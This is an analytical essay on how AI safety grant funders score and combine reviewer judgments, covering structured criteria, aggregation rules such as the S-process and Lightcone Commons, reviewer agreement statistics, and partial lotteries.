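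Research on job interviews also supports using written criteria. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a set standard. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated a correlation of 0.42 between structured interview scores and later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. A lead reviewer's video call with an applicant is often unstructured, and a small fund could add structure in an afternoon by writing six questions to ask every applicant.

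Hiring research makes Green-Lowe's proviso look weaker. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that gave managers a test-based recommendation for each applicant to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. Grant reviewers often work in the same small field as applicants, so they may know more about them than those managers did. Still, a fund that allows exceptions should count them, because a reviewer who overrules half the total scores is in effect using overall judgment.

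NIH has combined written criteria with overall judgment on a huge scale. For years its reviewers scored five criteria separately (significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment) and then gave an overall score, which NIH told them not to calculate as an average. Eblen and colleagues (2016) examined more than 123,700 applications in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes for National Institutes of Health Peer-Reviewed Applications*. The score for approach, meaning the research methods, best predicted the overall score, followed by significance. We can't tell from the scores alone whether reviewers cared most about methods or formed an overall opinion first and then looked for faults to match it in the methods, where faults are easiest to find.

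That second possibility matters for Green-Lowe's belief that most reviewers would have to lie to give a favourite high marks on written criteria. They may not have to, because one strong impression tends to colour every separate rating, usually without the rater noticing. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *NIH Peer Review: Criterion Scores Completely Account for Racial Disparities in Overall Impact Scores* (Erosheva et al., 2020) found that the gap between Black and white applicants was already present in the initial criterion scores, and that reviewers added little or nothing to it when they combined those into an overall score. Scoring five criteria separately had not removed the gap, whatever its cause.

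In 2025 NIH reduced the scored criteria to two, the importance of the research and its rigour and feasibility. Reviewers now only mark whether the applicant's expertise and resources are sufficient, partly to stop an applicant's fame from raising the score. *What’s wrong with grantmaking?* proposes a bigger separation for AI safety, in which funders judge the value of a project separately from the fitness of the person who would run it. This is easy when many people could run the project, but harder when the project depends mostly on one person, as with Robert Miles.

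### When success is hard to measure

Nearly all of this evidence depends on an outcome that researchers could check, such as a grade or a supervisor's rating. An AI safety fund can't check whether its rubric picks the projects that reduce risk most, so it can't expect the gains that Meehl and Dawes found. Green-Lowe's premise about feedback also applies to his own remedy, because reviewers can't work out how many points each criterion should get without learning which grants worked.

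A fund can still get some of the benefit by having reviewers score separate criteria before they judge the whole application. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman had interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time, using factual questions about their lives. When the interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving a single score. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he reports that the total of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the final intuitive score did just as well as the total. A lead reviewer could do the same with the physicist, scoring her plan, her earlier work and her budget before giving an overall verdict. This would take perhaps ten extra minutes, and the reviewer could still decide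 that the points were wrong.

Equal weights are riskier, because they help only if everyone knows whether a higher score on each criterion is better. Higher grades rarely indicate a worse student, but in AI safety, a brilliant record in machine learning makes a good project better and a harmful one more dangerous. The ARM Fund worries especially about grants that could speed up AI progress. A rubric that adds points for talent would reward both kinds of project. The chance of serious harm therefore needs its own question, and the answer should be able to stop a grant whatever its total score.

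## How several reviewers' scores become one decision

Suppose five reviewers score two applications from −5 to +5, and the fund's threshold is 2.9. All five give application A a 3. Application B gets 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1. A's average is 3.0 and B's is 2.6, so a fund that goes by averages approves A and rejects B, even though two reviewers gave B the highest possible score.

### Four rules

| Rule | A (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | B (5, 5, 1, 1, 1) |
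|---|---|---|
| Average above 2.9 | Approved | Rejected |
| Consensus: every score above 2.9 | Approved | Rejected |
| Average above 2.9, with a veto | Approved unless someone objects | Rejected |
| Single backer: at least one 5 | Rejected | Approved |

Under the average rule, every score counts, and if reviewers make unrelated mistakes, the overly generous scores and the overly harsh ones partly cancel. The Long-Term Future Fund used this rule, and the ARM Fund still does. But many decisions then depend on small differences. If one of A's reviewers changed a 3 to a 2, the average would drop to 2.8 and A would get nothing. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its threshold in late 2022, and Bergal (2023) calculated that, assuming the scores were consistent, the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year.

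Under a consensus rule, the least enthusiastic reviewer decides the outcome. A fund can apply the rule to the scores, as in the table, or have reviewers talk until they agree, which may also change their scores.

A veto rule is easier for an application to satisfy, because reviewers don't have to like it as long as none of them blocks it. A veto can only stop grants, so the fund needs another rule to choose them. If it combined a veto with the single-backer rule, B would pass unless one of its three lukewarm reviewers objected strongly enough to block it. They might not, because a 1 on this scale is still slightly positive. Coefficient Giving's process resembles a series of vetoes, since a grant needs a staff member to recommend it and senior people to approve it.

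Consensus, vetoes and single backers all let the reviewer with the most extreme opinion decide, so their effects change as a panel grows. The next table is for hypothetical reviewers who judge independently. Each one supports a good project 80% of the time, vetoes a good project 5% of the time, and strongly backs a weak project 3% of the time.

| Number of reviewers | Good project gets everyone's support | Good project escapes a mistaken veto | Weak project finds a backer |
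|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 3% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 14% |
| 12 | 7% | 54% | 31% |

Reviewers share information and prejudices, so adding more of them would probably reduce approvals less than if they judged independently. Even so, requiring consensus could work for a fund with three reviewers, but a fund with twelve would approve very little.

Another problem with the single-backer rule is that a reviewer can give every application a 5. A fund has to discourage reviewers from overusing top scores, for example by giving each one a limited amount of money to direct.

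### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses its S-process to turn several reviewers' scores into one decision. According to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on four to twelve reviewers, who work with them over a series of meetings. The funders can still reject the result.

Reviewers start by looking through the applications. For each one they want to assess, they draw a curve that shows how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. In a 2021 round they set the curve with three numbers:

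- the value of the first dollar
- how many dollars would be useful at all
- how the value falls between those two points, whether steadily, slowly at first or quickly at first

They also drew a curve for an imaginary organisation called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round.

The reviewers then met several times. The software showed where they disagreed, and they chose which disagreements to discuss. Between meetings they did more research, spoke to applicants and revised their curves, until the fund locked the curves at the end of the last main meeting. The software then allocated the money by taking the reviewers in turn, each time assigning $1,000 of that reviewer's share to the project where the reviewer thought the next dollar would do the most good. Every $1,000 moved a project further down its curves, so the next $1,000 might go to a different project.

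Take a single reviewer with $100,000 to direct. She thinks the value of another dollar to project X falls in a straight line from 10 to 0 at $100,000. For project Y it falls from 6 to 0 at $150,000. The first $40,000 all goes to X, because until then X's next dollar is worth more than Y's first. At $40,000 both are worth 6, and from there she funds both projects so that their next dollars stay equally valuable. If x and y are the amounts in thousands of dollars, then:

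10 − 0.1x = 6 − 0.04y

x + y = 100

The solution gives X about $57,000 and Y about $43,000, and another dollar to either would be worth about 4.3. Summed over every $1,000, this split produces about 629 units of value, compared with 500 if X had received the whole $100,000. A fund that scored X higher and then approved its full budget would have lost a fifth of the possible benefit.

The split also depends on how much money applicants say they can use. Suppose X's applicants persuade the reviewer that they can use $200,000, and she still values the first dollar at 10. X now gets about $89,000 and Y about $11,000, because X's line slopes down more gently and every later dollar scores higher than before. Applicants therefore have a reason to ask for a lot. A careful reviewer who notices the problem can bend the line to compensate.

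The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the reviewers. He decides how valuable the first dollar each reviewer directs would be, and how quickly that value falls once her best ideas are funded. If he trusts one reviewer much more than the others, her favourites get more money even if every reviewer's opinion of the projects stays the same.

In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen discussed the method with Oliver Habryka, who helped develop it and now runs Lightcone Commons. Habryka stressed that the funder decides last. Reviewers rank far more spending than they expect to direct, so the funder can see exactly which grants another million dollars would fund before deciding whether to spend it. Tallinn has often spent more than expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records $21 million for the first half of 2023,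 against a forecast of $10 million, and $19.86 million for the main 2024 round, against a forecast of $5 to $15 million.

Moving last also lets the funder look for cheating. Suppose two reviewers with $50,000 each both love a project that needs $40,000. If both say so, each pays $20,000 and has $30,000 left for other favourites. If one pretends not to care, the other pays the full $40,000 and the pretender keeps all $50,000. Habryka wants funders to watch for this and to defer less to reviewers who do it. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that people can game the method to some extent but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. He has seen a lot of reviewers' behaviour, having reviewed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, but he would be least likely to notice the reviewers who pretended successfully.

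Suppose that under this process A and B each need $150,000, and each of the five reviewers directs $100,000. The two reviewers who admire B put it at the top of their lists and give it $75,000 each. The other three can't stop them, and they spend their own money elsewhere. All five think A is fairly good, but if each of them has $100,000 worth of projects they like better, A gets nothing.

Project A would do better in a year with more money. In the second half of 2021, the fund distributed $9.6 million, and any one of its reviewers, given the whole amount, would have returned a good part of it. A project then needed only one reviewer who thought funding it was better than saving the money. In 2026, by contrast, Mowshowitz would happily have spent far more than the round had available. The same software can therefore make grants easier to get in one year than in another.

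### The 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes two changes. The fund divided its twelve reviewers into a Main Track, a Freedom Track for work on liberty and the abuse of concentrated authority, and a Fairness Track for work on discrimination and unequal access to AI. It also added a simulated reviewer, whose curves are the average of those of all the human reviewers. An applicant's total is the sum of the recommendations from the three tracks and the simulated reviewer.

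| Source of recommendation | Human reviewers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average reviewer | None | $1.69 million | $3.58 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund forecast $2 to $4 million for each of its two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, in 2025, but the three Freedom reviewers directed nearly eight times as much as the three Fairness reviewers. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each reviewer and can adjust the final amounts, so most of that gap probably reflects his choices.

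A separate track can protect a minority view. In 2024, seven organisations, including research groups at Brown University and the University of California, Berkeley, received money only from the Fairness Track. Together they received about $1.45 million, nearly two-thirds of what that track recommended. If a single panel had averaged its reviewers' scores, most of them would probably have received nothing.

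The simulated reviewer instead helps applicants like application A, which several people like but nobody ranks first. In 2024 it recommended $27,000 for History Lab, $70,000 for Pour Demain and $97,000 for The Future Society, none of which received any money from a human reviewer. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $336,000 for The Future Society, while the simulated reviewer recommended nothing.

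In 2025 the simulated reviewer allocated nothing to 57 of the fund's 88 listed recommendations. One of the 57 was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which got nearly all its money from the three Freedom reviewers. This doesn't mean that the average reviewer thought these projects were bad, because the simulated reviewer had only a tenth of the money, and a project that others have already funded has moved down its curve. But much of the round did depend on small groups of supporters, since 30 of the 88 recommendations got all their money from one track.

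In another 2025 change, applicants could ask for part of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too, and the software raised the evaluations of those who asked for one. FAR AI, a research organisation, chose a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it has to raise almost $2.9 million to collect its full pledge of $719,000. FAR AI also got $676,000 from the simulated reviewer, more than any other applicant, and the boost may be part of the reason. Habryka plans to leave this special treatment out of Lightcone Commons, where reviewers would judge for themselves whether a pledge makes a grant more worthwhile.

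The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks for 2026. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* forecast $10 to $20 million for the Main Track and again $2 to $4 million for each of the other two, with recommendations due in September. The three themed rounds had $2 to $4 million each, with recommendations due by the end of November.

Mowshowitz reported in the summer that the main process was under a lot of strain. Reviewers faced more than 200 applications, even after the fund filtered out those without an initial endorsement. The fund expected about 30 hours of work from each reviewer, or about nine minutes per application with no time for meetings. Mowshowitz worked longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. He also found it hard to express many conflicting considerations as a single value for the next dollar.

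This matters especially for the simulated average. A reviewer who is keen on a project has usually looked at it closely, but the average also includes the curves of reviewers who spent a few minutes on it. If those reviewers enter low values because they haven't found a reason to be excited, the average underrates projects that take time to understand.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the cost

Lightcone Commons applies the same method to several funders at once. The funders can rank projects themselves as well as follow reviewers, and those who want the same project split its cost.

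For example, one funder is giving $4 million and wants a project to have up to $100,000. Another is giving $1 million and wants it to have up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their giving, so the larger funder pays $80,000 and the smaller pays $20,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of $70,000. If either changes budget or priorities, the software recalculates everyone's share.

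Without a rule like this, each funder would prefer to wait and let the other pay. Lightcone Commons describes its rule as imperfect but "good enough". One imperfection is that the shares depend only on money inside the round. If the larger funder brought in only $1 million and gave away its other $3 million privately, the two funders would split the first $100,000 equally, and the larger funder would save $30,000. But it would lose the chance to share the cost of its private grants, which makes this approach less attractive.

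Nobody can veto another funder's grants, and the Lightcone Commons launch announcement rules out restrictions on what reviewers recommend. Each funder must approve their own final list, and when one makes a change, the others can respond. If the funders kept making changes in response to each other, Habryka would arrange a compromise or remove a funder from the round.

Reviewers don't have to look at every application, which should relieve the strain that Mowshowitz described. He plans to ignore most projects outside his main interests. In his conversation with Chen, Habryka called it insane to make every reviewer read everything. However, a funder can then learn very little from a project's absence from a reviewer's list. If two reviewers liked project B and the other three never opened it, their lists would look the same as if those three had studied it and found it worthless. To tell the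 difference, a funder would need reviewers to mark which applications they had read and turned down.

The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which decided by averaging scores, each planned to put about $2 million into the first round, so they would share costs with donors who follow individual reviewers. On 10 November, one Lightcone Commons reviewer published an account of what they had funded and why. Such explanations are easier to ask for under a single-backer rule because each grant has identifiable supporters, whereas no one reviewer makes the decision when five people's scores are averaged.

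### The case for the keenest reviewer

If a few grants produce most of the value, a fund loses more by missing one of them than by funding many failures. Suppose a fund makes 20 grants, of which 19 produce 1 unit of benefit each and one produces 100. Missing the big success would lose more than five times as much benefit as missing all the others together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the S-process to favor projects that at least one reviewer is excited about. It warns that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

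Venture capital firms also have to turn several people's judgments into one decision. *Catching Outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) documented that major firms often let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early-stage investment, with the stated aim of not missing exceptional companies. The same firms required a majority for later-stage investments, when they had more information. This shows what experienced investors choose to do when their own money is at stake, but it doesn't prove that they pick better companies that way. An AI safety fund making a first grant to an unknown researcher is in much the same position as an early-stage investor, although the fund may never find out whether its decision was right.

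AI safety has its own examples of small early grants that turned out well, such as those to MATS and Robert Miles. People chose these examples because they succeeded, and we don't know how five reviewers would have scored them. They support the claim that outliers exist, but are much weaker support for the claim that outliers tend to divide reviewers, which the single-backer rule also depends on.

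An average can favour outliers too, if the fund averages estimates of value instead of scores. Suppose a 1 means 2 units of benefit per $1,000, a 3 means 10 and a 5 means 100. All five reviewers then value A at 10 units, while two value B at 100 and three value it at 2. B now wins easily, with an average of 41.2. It lost before because the two reviewers who favoured it thought it was ten times as good as A but could not score it above 5.

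The fund's simulated reviewer averages reviewers' curves, so strong enthusiasm can affect the result, but so can exaggeration. If one reviewer multiplied all her values by 1,000, she would almost entirely determine a plain average. To prevent this, the fund weighted the curves in 2025 to give each reviewer equal influence.

### The case against

The person most excited about a project may be the one most mistaken about it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should, even if everyone means well and is right on average. The danger grows with the size of the group, as the last column of the earlier table shows.

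The curse also applies to the field as a whole. An applicant who can approach five funds needs only one to say yes, even if every fund averages its reviewers' scores. Four funders refused to support Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $288,000 for it in 2024. A rule for combining scores can't settle which funders were right about the group.

When a reviewer overrates a project, the result is usually wasted money. The S-process limits the waste because each reviewer has a limited share to give, and every dollar she gives to a bad project is one she can't give to her next favourite. But this doesn't stop her from funding a harmful project. If two reviewers give B a 5 and three give it −5 because they think it would speed up dangerous AI research, the average is −1, and a fund that averages scores rejects it. In the S-process, the three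 can argue against B and refuse to contribute, but the other two can still fund it. If those two are wrong, everybody else bears the harm. Venture capitalists have less reason to worry about this, since the most they can lose on an investment is the money they put in.

Reviewers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund can publicly disendorse a grant. They did so for three of the 168 recommendations that it listed in 2024 and 2025:

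| Organisation | Recommended | Reviewers who disendorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter Cities Institute (2024) | $119,000 | At least two |
| Ovelle Bio (2025) | $667,000 | At least two |
| Zig Zag Technology (2025) | $30,000 | One |

These three cases probably understate how often reviewers objected, because some would rather not criticise an applicant or a colleague in public. For Ovelle Bio, the simulated average reviewer recommended $108,000 of the total, because some reviewers' enthusiasm outweighed others' doubts. Replacing the single-backer rule with an average of the reviewers' curves would therefore not necessarily have stopped that grant.

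There is even less evidence about actual harm. In November 2026, Young asked for examples of the most harmful grants from 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's charitable fund let many individuals give away its money (*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*). He suspected that the field was entering another such period and wanted Lightcone Commons to learn from the last one. His question suggests that there was no well-known list. Harmful grants may be rare, or funders may not have looked for them. People who know of one also have good reasons not to name it on a public website.

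A fund could keep the single-backer rule for ordinary disagreements and let reviewers veto a project only over potential harm. The reviewer would have to state in writing what damage the project might do, and someone other than its backer would decide whether the objection was serious. A score of 1 would then not block B, but a well-argued −5 could. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn can already make that decision because he has the final say.

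A veto can also expand beyond its original purpose. Habryka, who was about to launch a competing platform, told Chen that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's managers had blocked Speculation Grants, the fund's fast advance payments, to all advocacy organisations in the 2026 round. He guessed that this affected about 25 organisations and delayed between $3 million and $10 million. If he is right, the managers overruled individual backers across a whole category of work before the round's reviewers had decided anything.

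The Survival and Flourishing Fund could test part of this argument with its own records. They show which grants its simulated average reviewer would have made with the whole budget, and which went ahead only because a few people insisted. In a few years, the fund could ask outsiders to judge how the projects turned out, without telling them which group each project was in. If the projects with a few determined supporters included most of the big successes, funding them would have been worth the extra failures.

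## How far reviewers agree, and whether their scores predict success

A fund's decisions depend partly on who happens to review each application, whether the fund averages scores or follows the most enthusiastic reviewer. Researchers usually measure how closely reviewers agree as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Reliability is 1 if reviewers always agree on an application's score, and 0 if scores depend only on the reviewer and on chance.

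Low agreement between reviewers limits how accurate any scoring scheme can be. In the standard statistical model, the correlation between scores and the applications' true quality can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. If reliability is 0.25, the correlation is at most 0.5, and converting the scores to ranks or letters won't add information. High agreement doesn't guarantee good choices. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees that both chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly.

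### Many reviewers, the same applications

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) simulated NIH review by giving 25 real applications to 43 reviewers, most of whom scored two each. They found no agreement among the reviewers on which applications were better. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a number, so two people who listed the same number of weaknesses could give quite different scores.

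But all 25 applications had won NIH funding, some immediately and the rest after revision (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*), so the group was strong overall. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that a result of zero is quite likely under those conditions. Suppose that among all applicants, differences in quality contribute 3 units of variance to the scores and everything else contributes 5. Reliability is then 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.38. Among the best applications, quality might contribute only 0.3 units, while everything else still contributes 5 because the reviewers are just as careful as before. Reliability then drops to about 0.06.

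The same thing happened with real scores. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva and her co-authors examined 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. A single review had a reliability of 0.37 across all 72, but the estimates were low, and sometimes zero, when they included only the top few applications.

This is evidence that NIH's reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, but it is less reassuring for a fund that has already removed the weak applications and must choose among the rest. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) studied that problem with far more data in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*. They had 412 scientists review 48 applications that had all eventually won NIH funding, with about 26 reviews for each. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only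 0.2, and the researchers estimated that reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because publications are easy to count. They agreed much less about the significance of the research, which is closer to what an AI safety reviewer must judge when assessing a theory of change.

Agreement is higher when the pool includes weaker applications. In the 2,267 British applications that Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues analysed, the mean rank correlation was 0.24 between two reviewers and 0.19 between a reviewer and the best AI model. It was 0.38 between members of the final panels, even though they scored only shortlisted applications. However, panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so they would have agreed less if they had scored independently.

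Norwegian figures are similar. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and found that single reviews had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts who scored applications for EU research fellowships and training, even before discussing them. So a fund can't assume its own reviewers disagree as much as those in Britain or Norway.

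The Norwegian data also suggest that standardising scores, the usual remedy for harsh and generous reviewers, would barely help. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's general harshness or generosity, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from reviewers reacting differently to particular applications. Specialists chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than ordinary panel members, possibly because they noticed problems that others missed, or because they got the most complicated applications. AI safety funds rely heavily on specialists, so they shouldn't expect expertise to produce agreement.

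### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the experiment in 2014, and the organisers of the 2021 conference repeated it on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

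| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Committees made different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions expected from chance alone | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed on most papers mainly because both rejected most of them. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers, so even a small panel's unanimous decision can depend on luck.

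Choosing fewer papers made the results more arbitrary. In 2021, the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. The Alignment Project and Astral Codex Ten were somewhat less selective, but each approved fewer than one application in ten.

The committees also flagged papers for possible ethical problems. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. A single reviewer may easily miss potential harm, so a fund that lets reviewers veto dangerous projects should ask every reviewer about it.

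These experiments are closer to AI safety than the medical ones, since many AI safety reviewers come from machine learning. However, the NeurIPS committees judged finished papers, had at least three reviewers for nearly every one, and let authors reply to criticism. Grant reviewers judge work that doesn't exist yet, which probably makes agreement harder. But reviewers at a small fund often know each other and share assumptions, so they might agree more than the NeurIPS committees did without being right more often.

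### How much extra reviewers help

Averaging several scores raises reliability because some of the reviewers' individual errors cancel. Let r be the reliability of one review. Differences between applications account for a share r of the variation in scores, and everything else accounts for 1 − r. If a fund averages k independent reviews, the second part shrinks to (1 − r) ÷ k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

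r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With the British figure of r = 0.24 and three reviewers, it gives 0.72 ÷ 1.48, or about 0.49. The last column of the table shows what this would mean for a fund that approves a fifth of its applications, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Reviewers per application | Reliability of the average | Approved applications that a second, equally large panel would also approve |
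|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 50% |
| 13 | 0.80 | 65% |

Even with thirteen reviewers, a third of the grants would go to different applicants if the fund repeated the process with new reviewers. These figures are approximate because the formula treats 0.24, an average of rank correlations, as an ordinary correlation between scores. The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors, but adding reviewers won't remove a blind spot they all share.

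Thirteen reviewers would be far too many for most AI safety funds. The Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. At an hour per review, thirteen reviews of each would have taken about 11,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for six full-time people. The fund could have limited extra reviewers to applications near its threshold, but reviewers agree least on those. Forscher and colleagues' results imply that a single review of a strong application has a reliability of about 0.08, so reaching 0.8 would take nearly 50 reviewers.

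Discussion doesn't obviously resolve disagreement among reviewers. Carnes and Pier reported in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017) that the members of a panel can come to agree more with each other while separate panels come to agree less.

AI safety funders don't seem to have published figures on how far their reviewers agree. The closest figure is probably the correlation of 0.55 among Astral Codex Ten's biology reviewers, which is fairly high but comes from another subject. If the Long-Term Future Fund's lead reviewers and its chair agreed about as much as the British reviewers, the average of two independent scores would have had a reliability of 0.39. A lead reviewer who calls applicants and reads their earlier work might score more reliably, but could also persuade the second reader before he forms his own view. Any fund that keeps its reviewers' original scores could quickly calculate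 how far they agree.

### Do higher scores lead to better results?

Reviewers can disagree a lot and still be right on average. In the largest test, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 funded NIH applications from 1980 to 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces their 2015 paper. Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, a score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 20% fewer citations. The difference was still 15% after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' publication records, careers and universities, so reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

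In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH now rarely funds anything with a worse score. Among these, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, 17% produced no citations at all.

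The two analyses are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Citations vary so widely between grants that a score can be nearly useless for predicting one project's success and still be useful across thousands. Fang and colleagues found that each percentile point corresponded to a difference of about 10 citations on average, while the average grant in the full dataset received 291. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the debate, suggests that scores distinguish the top 2% of applications but carry essentially no information from there to the 20% mark. That goes a little too far, because the comparisons showed no significant difference between applications with neighbouring scores, but there could still be a gradual decline over the whole range.

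Cortes and Lawrence checked citations seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference and found no significant correlation with reviewers' scores among 414 accepted papers. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether a grant application deserved funding in more than 80% of cases when it was weak, but in only about a third of cases when it was among the best.

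Citations are a poor measure of success for an AI safety fund. A private briefing that changes a government's policy may get none, and a widely cited paper may mostly help companies build more powerful AI. The NIH results therefore give some reason to trust reviewers to screen out weak applications, but less reason to trust their exact ranking of the rest.

### Looking back at AI safety grants

A few people have tried to check how AI safety grants turned out. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of 23 early grants worth about $800,000. He judged that six had done better than expected, five about as well as expected and three less well than hoped, and that three had been unsuccessful. He found too little public information to judge the other six, which had received more than a third of the money. He excluded five more grants because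 of a perceived conflict of interest.

This is a reasonable record for a fund that intended to take risks, but the estimate is rough. Sempere was the only judge, consulted few people and searched quickly. When he followed up on some grantees with no visible results, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also judged projects against what people had expected of them, so a modest project that met modest expectations counted as a success. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to him to do much better, which supports giving weight to an applicant's track record. But he didn't compare the results with the reviewers' scores or check what happened to rejected applicants, so his review can't show whether the fund chose well.

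Austin Chen was one of the investors who bought stakes in a round of forecasting projects. In *Austin's Scores*, he later estimated the dollar value of what each project had achieved. By his estimates, three projects accounted for almost all of the value. He remembered thinking when they applied that one was very promising, one was too geeky ever to deliver anything, and one looked like a scam. He suspected that he and the other investors had not been very good at picking the winners.

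Chen misjudged two of three projects, but three projects are too few to show how good a reviewer is. He thought his dollar estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, and he noticed that the money and time spent on a project influenced him, which makes it harder to judge results fairly. Still, his experience fits the idea that outliers are hard to recognise in advance. If he had been the only reviewer, the two projects he doubted would probably not have been funded.

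Sempere was surprised that neither a large donor nor the fund had done a similar review before, and public ones still seem rare. A small fund would struggle to learn much about its scores from such a review. If scores and results had a correlation of 0.1, slightly stronger than Fang and colleagues found, a researcher would need about 780 grants for an 80% chance of detecting it. The Long-Term Future Fund has made only a few more grants than that in its history, and its scores were imprecise except near the threshold. Funders could learn more by pooling their records and also following up rejected applicants.

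### Drawing lots near the threshold

If reviewers can't reliably rank the applications near the threshold, a fund could use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak applications and may approve a few outstanding ones, then the fund draws lots among the rest until the money runs out. Fang and colleagues proposed random awards within the best 20% of NIH applications, and Pier's team suggested something similar.

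The fund has to decide how close to the threshold an application must be to enter the draw. It could use the standard error, which estimates how far an average would typically move with different reviewers. The physicist's original scores of 8, 7 and 5 average 6.7, with a standard error of about 0.9. If the threshold were 7, she would enter the draw. So would many other applicants, since three scores give a very imprecise average.

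The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applicants and winners became more diverse in the first three years, and that the trial has been extended to 2028. The Academy's chief executive thinks rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). In its 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications.

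These results cover who applied and who won, so they don't show whether the lottery funded better or worse research than reviewers would have chosen. In *Promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial*, the Academy promised a fuller analysis after the end of the trial. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the change in applicants came from the lottery and how much from the publicity around it.

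The main objection to a lottery is that it throws away weak but real information. Suppose a funder has scores spread evenly over the best 20 percentile points and can afford half of the applications. The average percentile of the funded applications would be 5 if it chose the better-scoring half, and 10 if it drew lots. Fang and colleagues' estimate from NIH data puts that five-point difference at about 48 citations per grant, or roughly a sixth of the average in the full dataset. The true loss may be smaller, because they couldn't adjust for the year of each grant, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But a loss of that size would be large for a funder that had already paid for the reviews.

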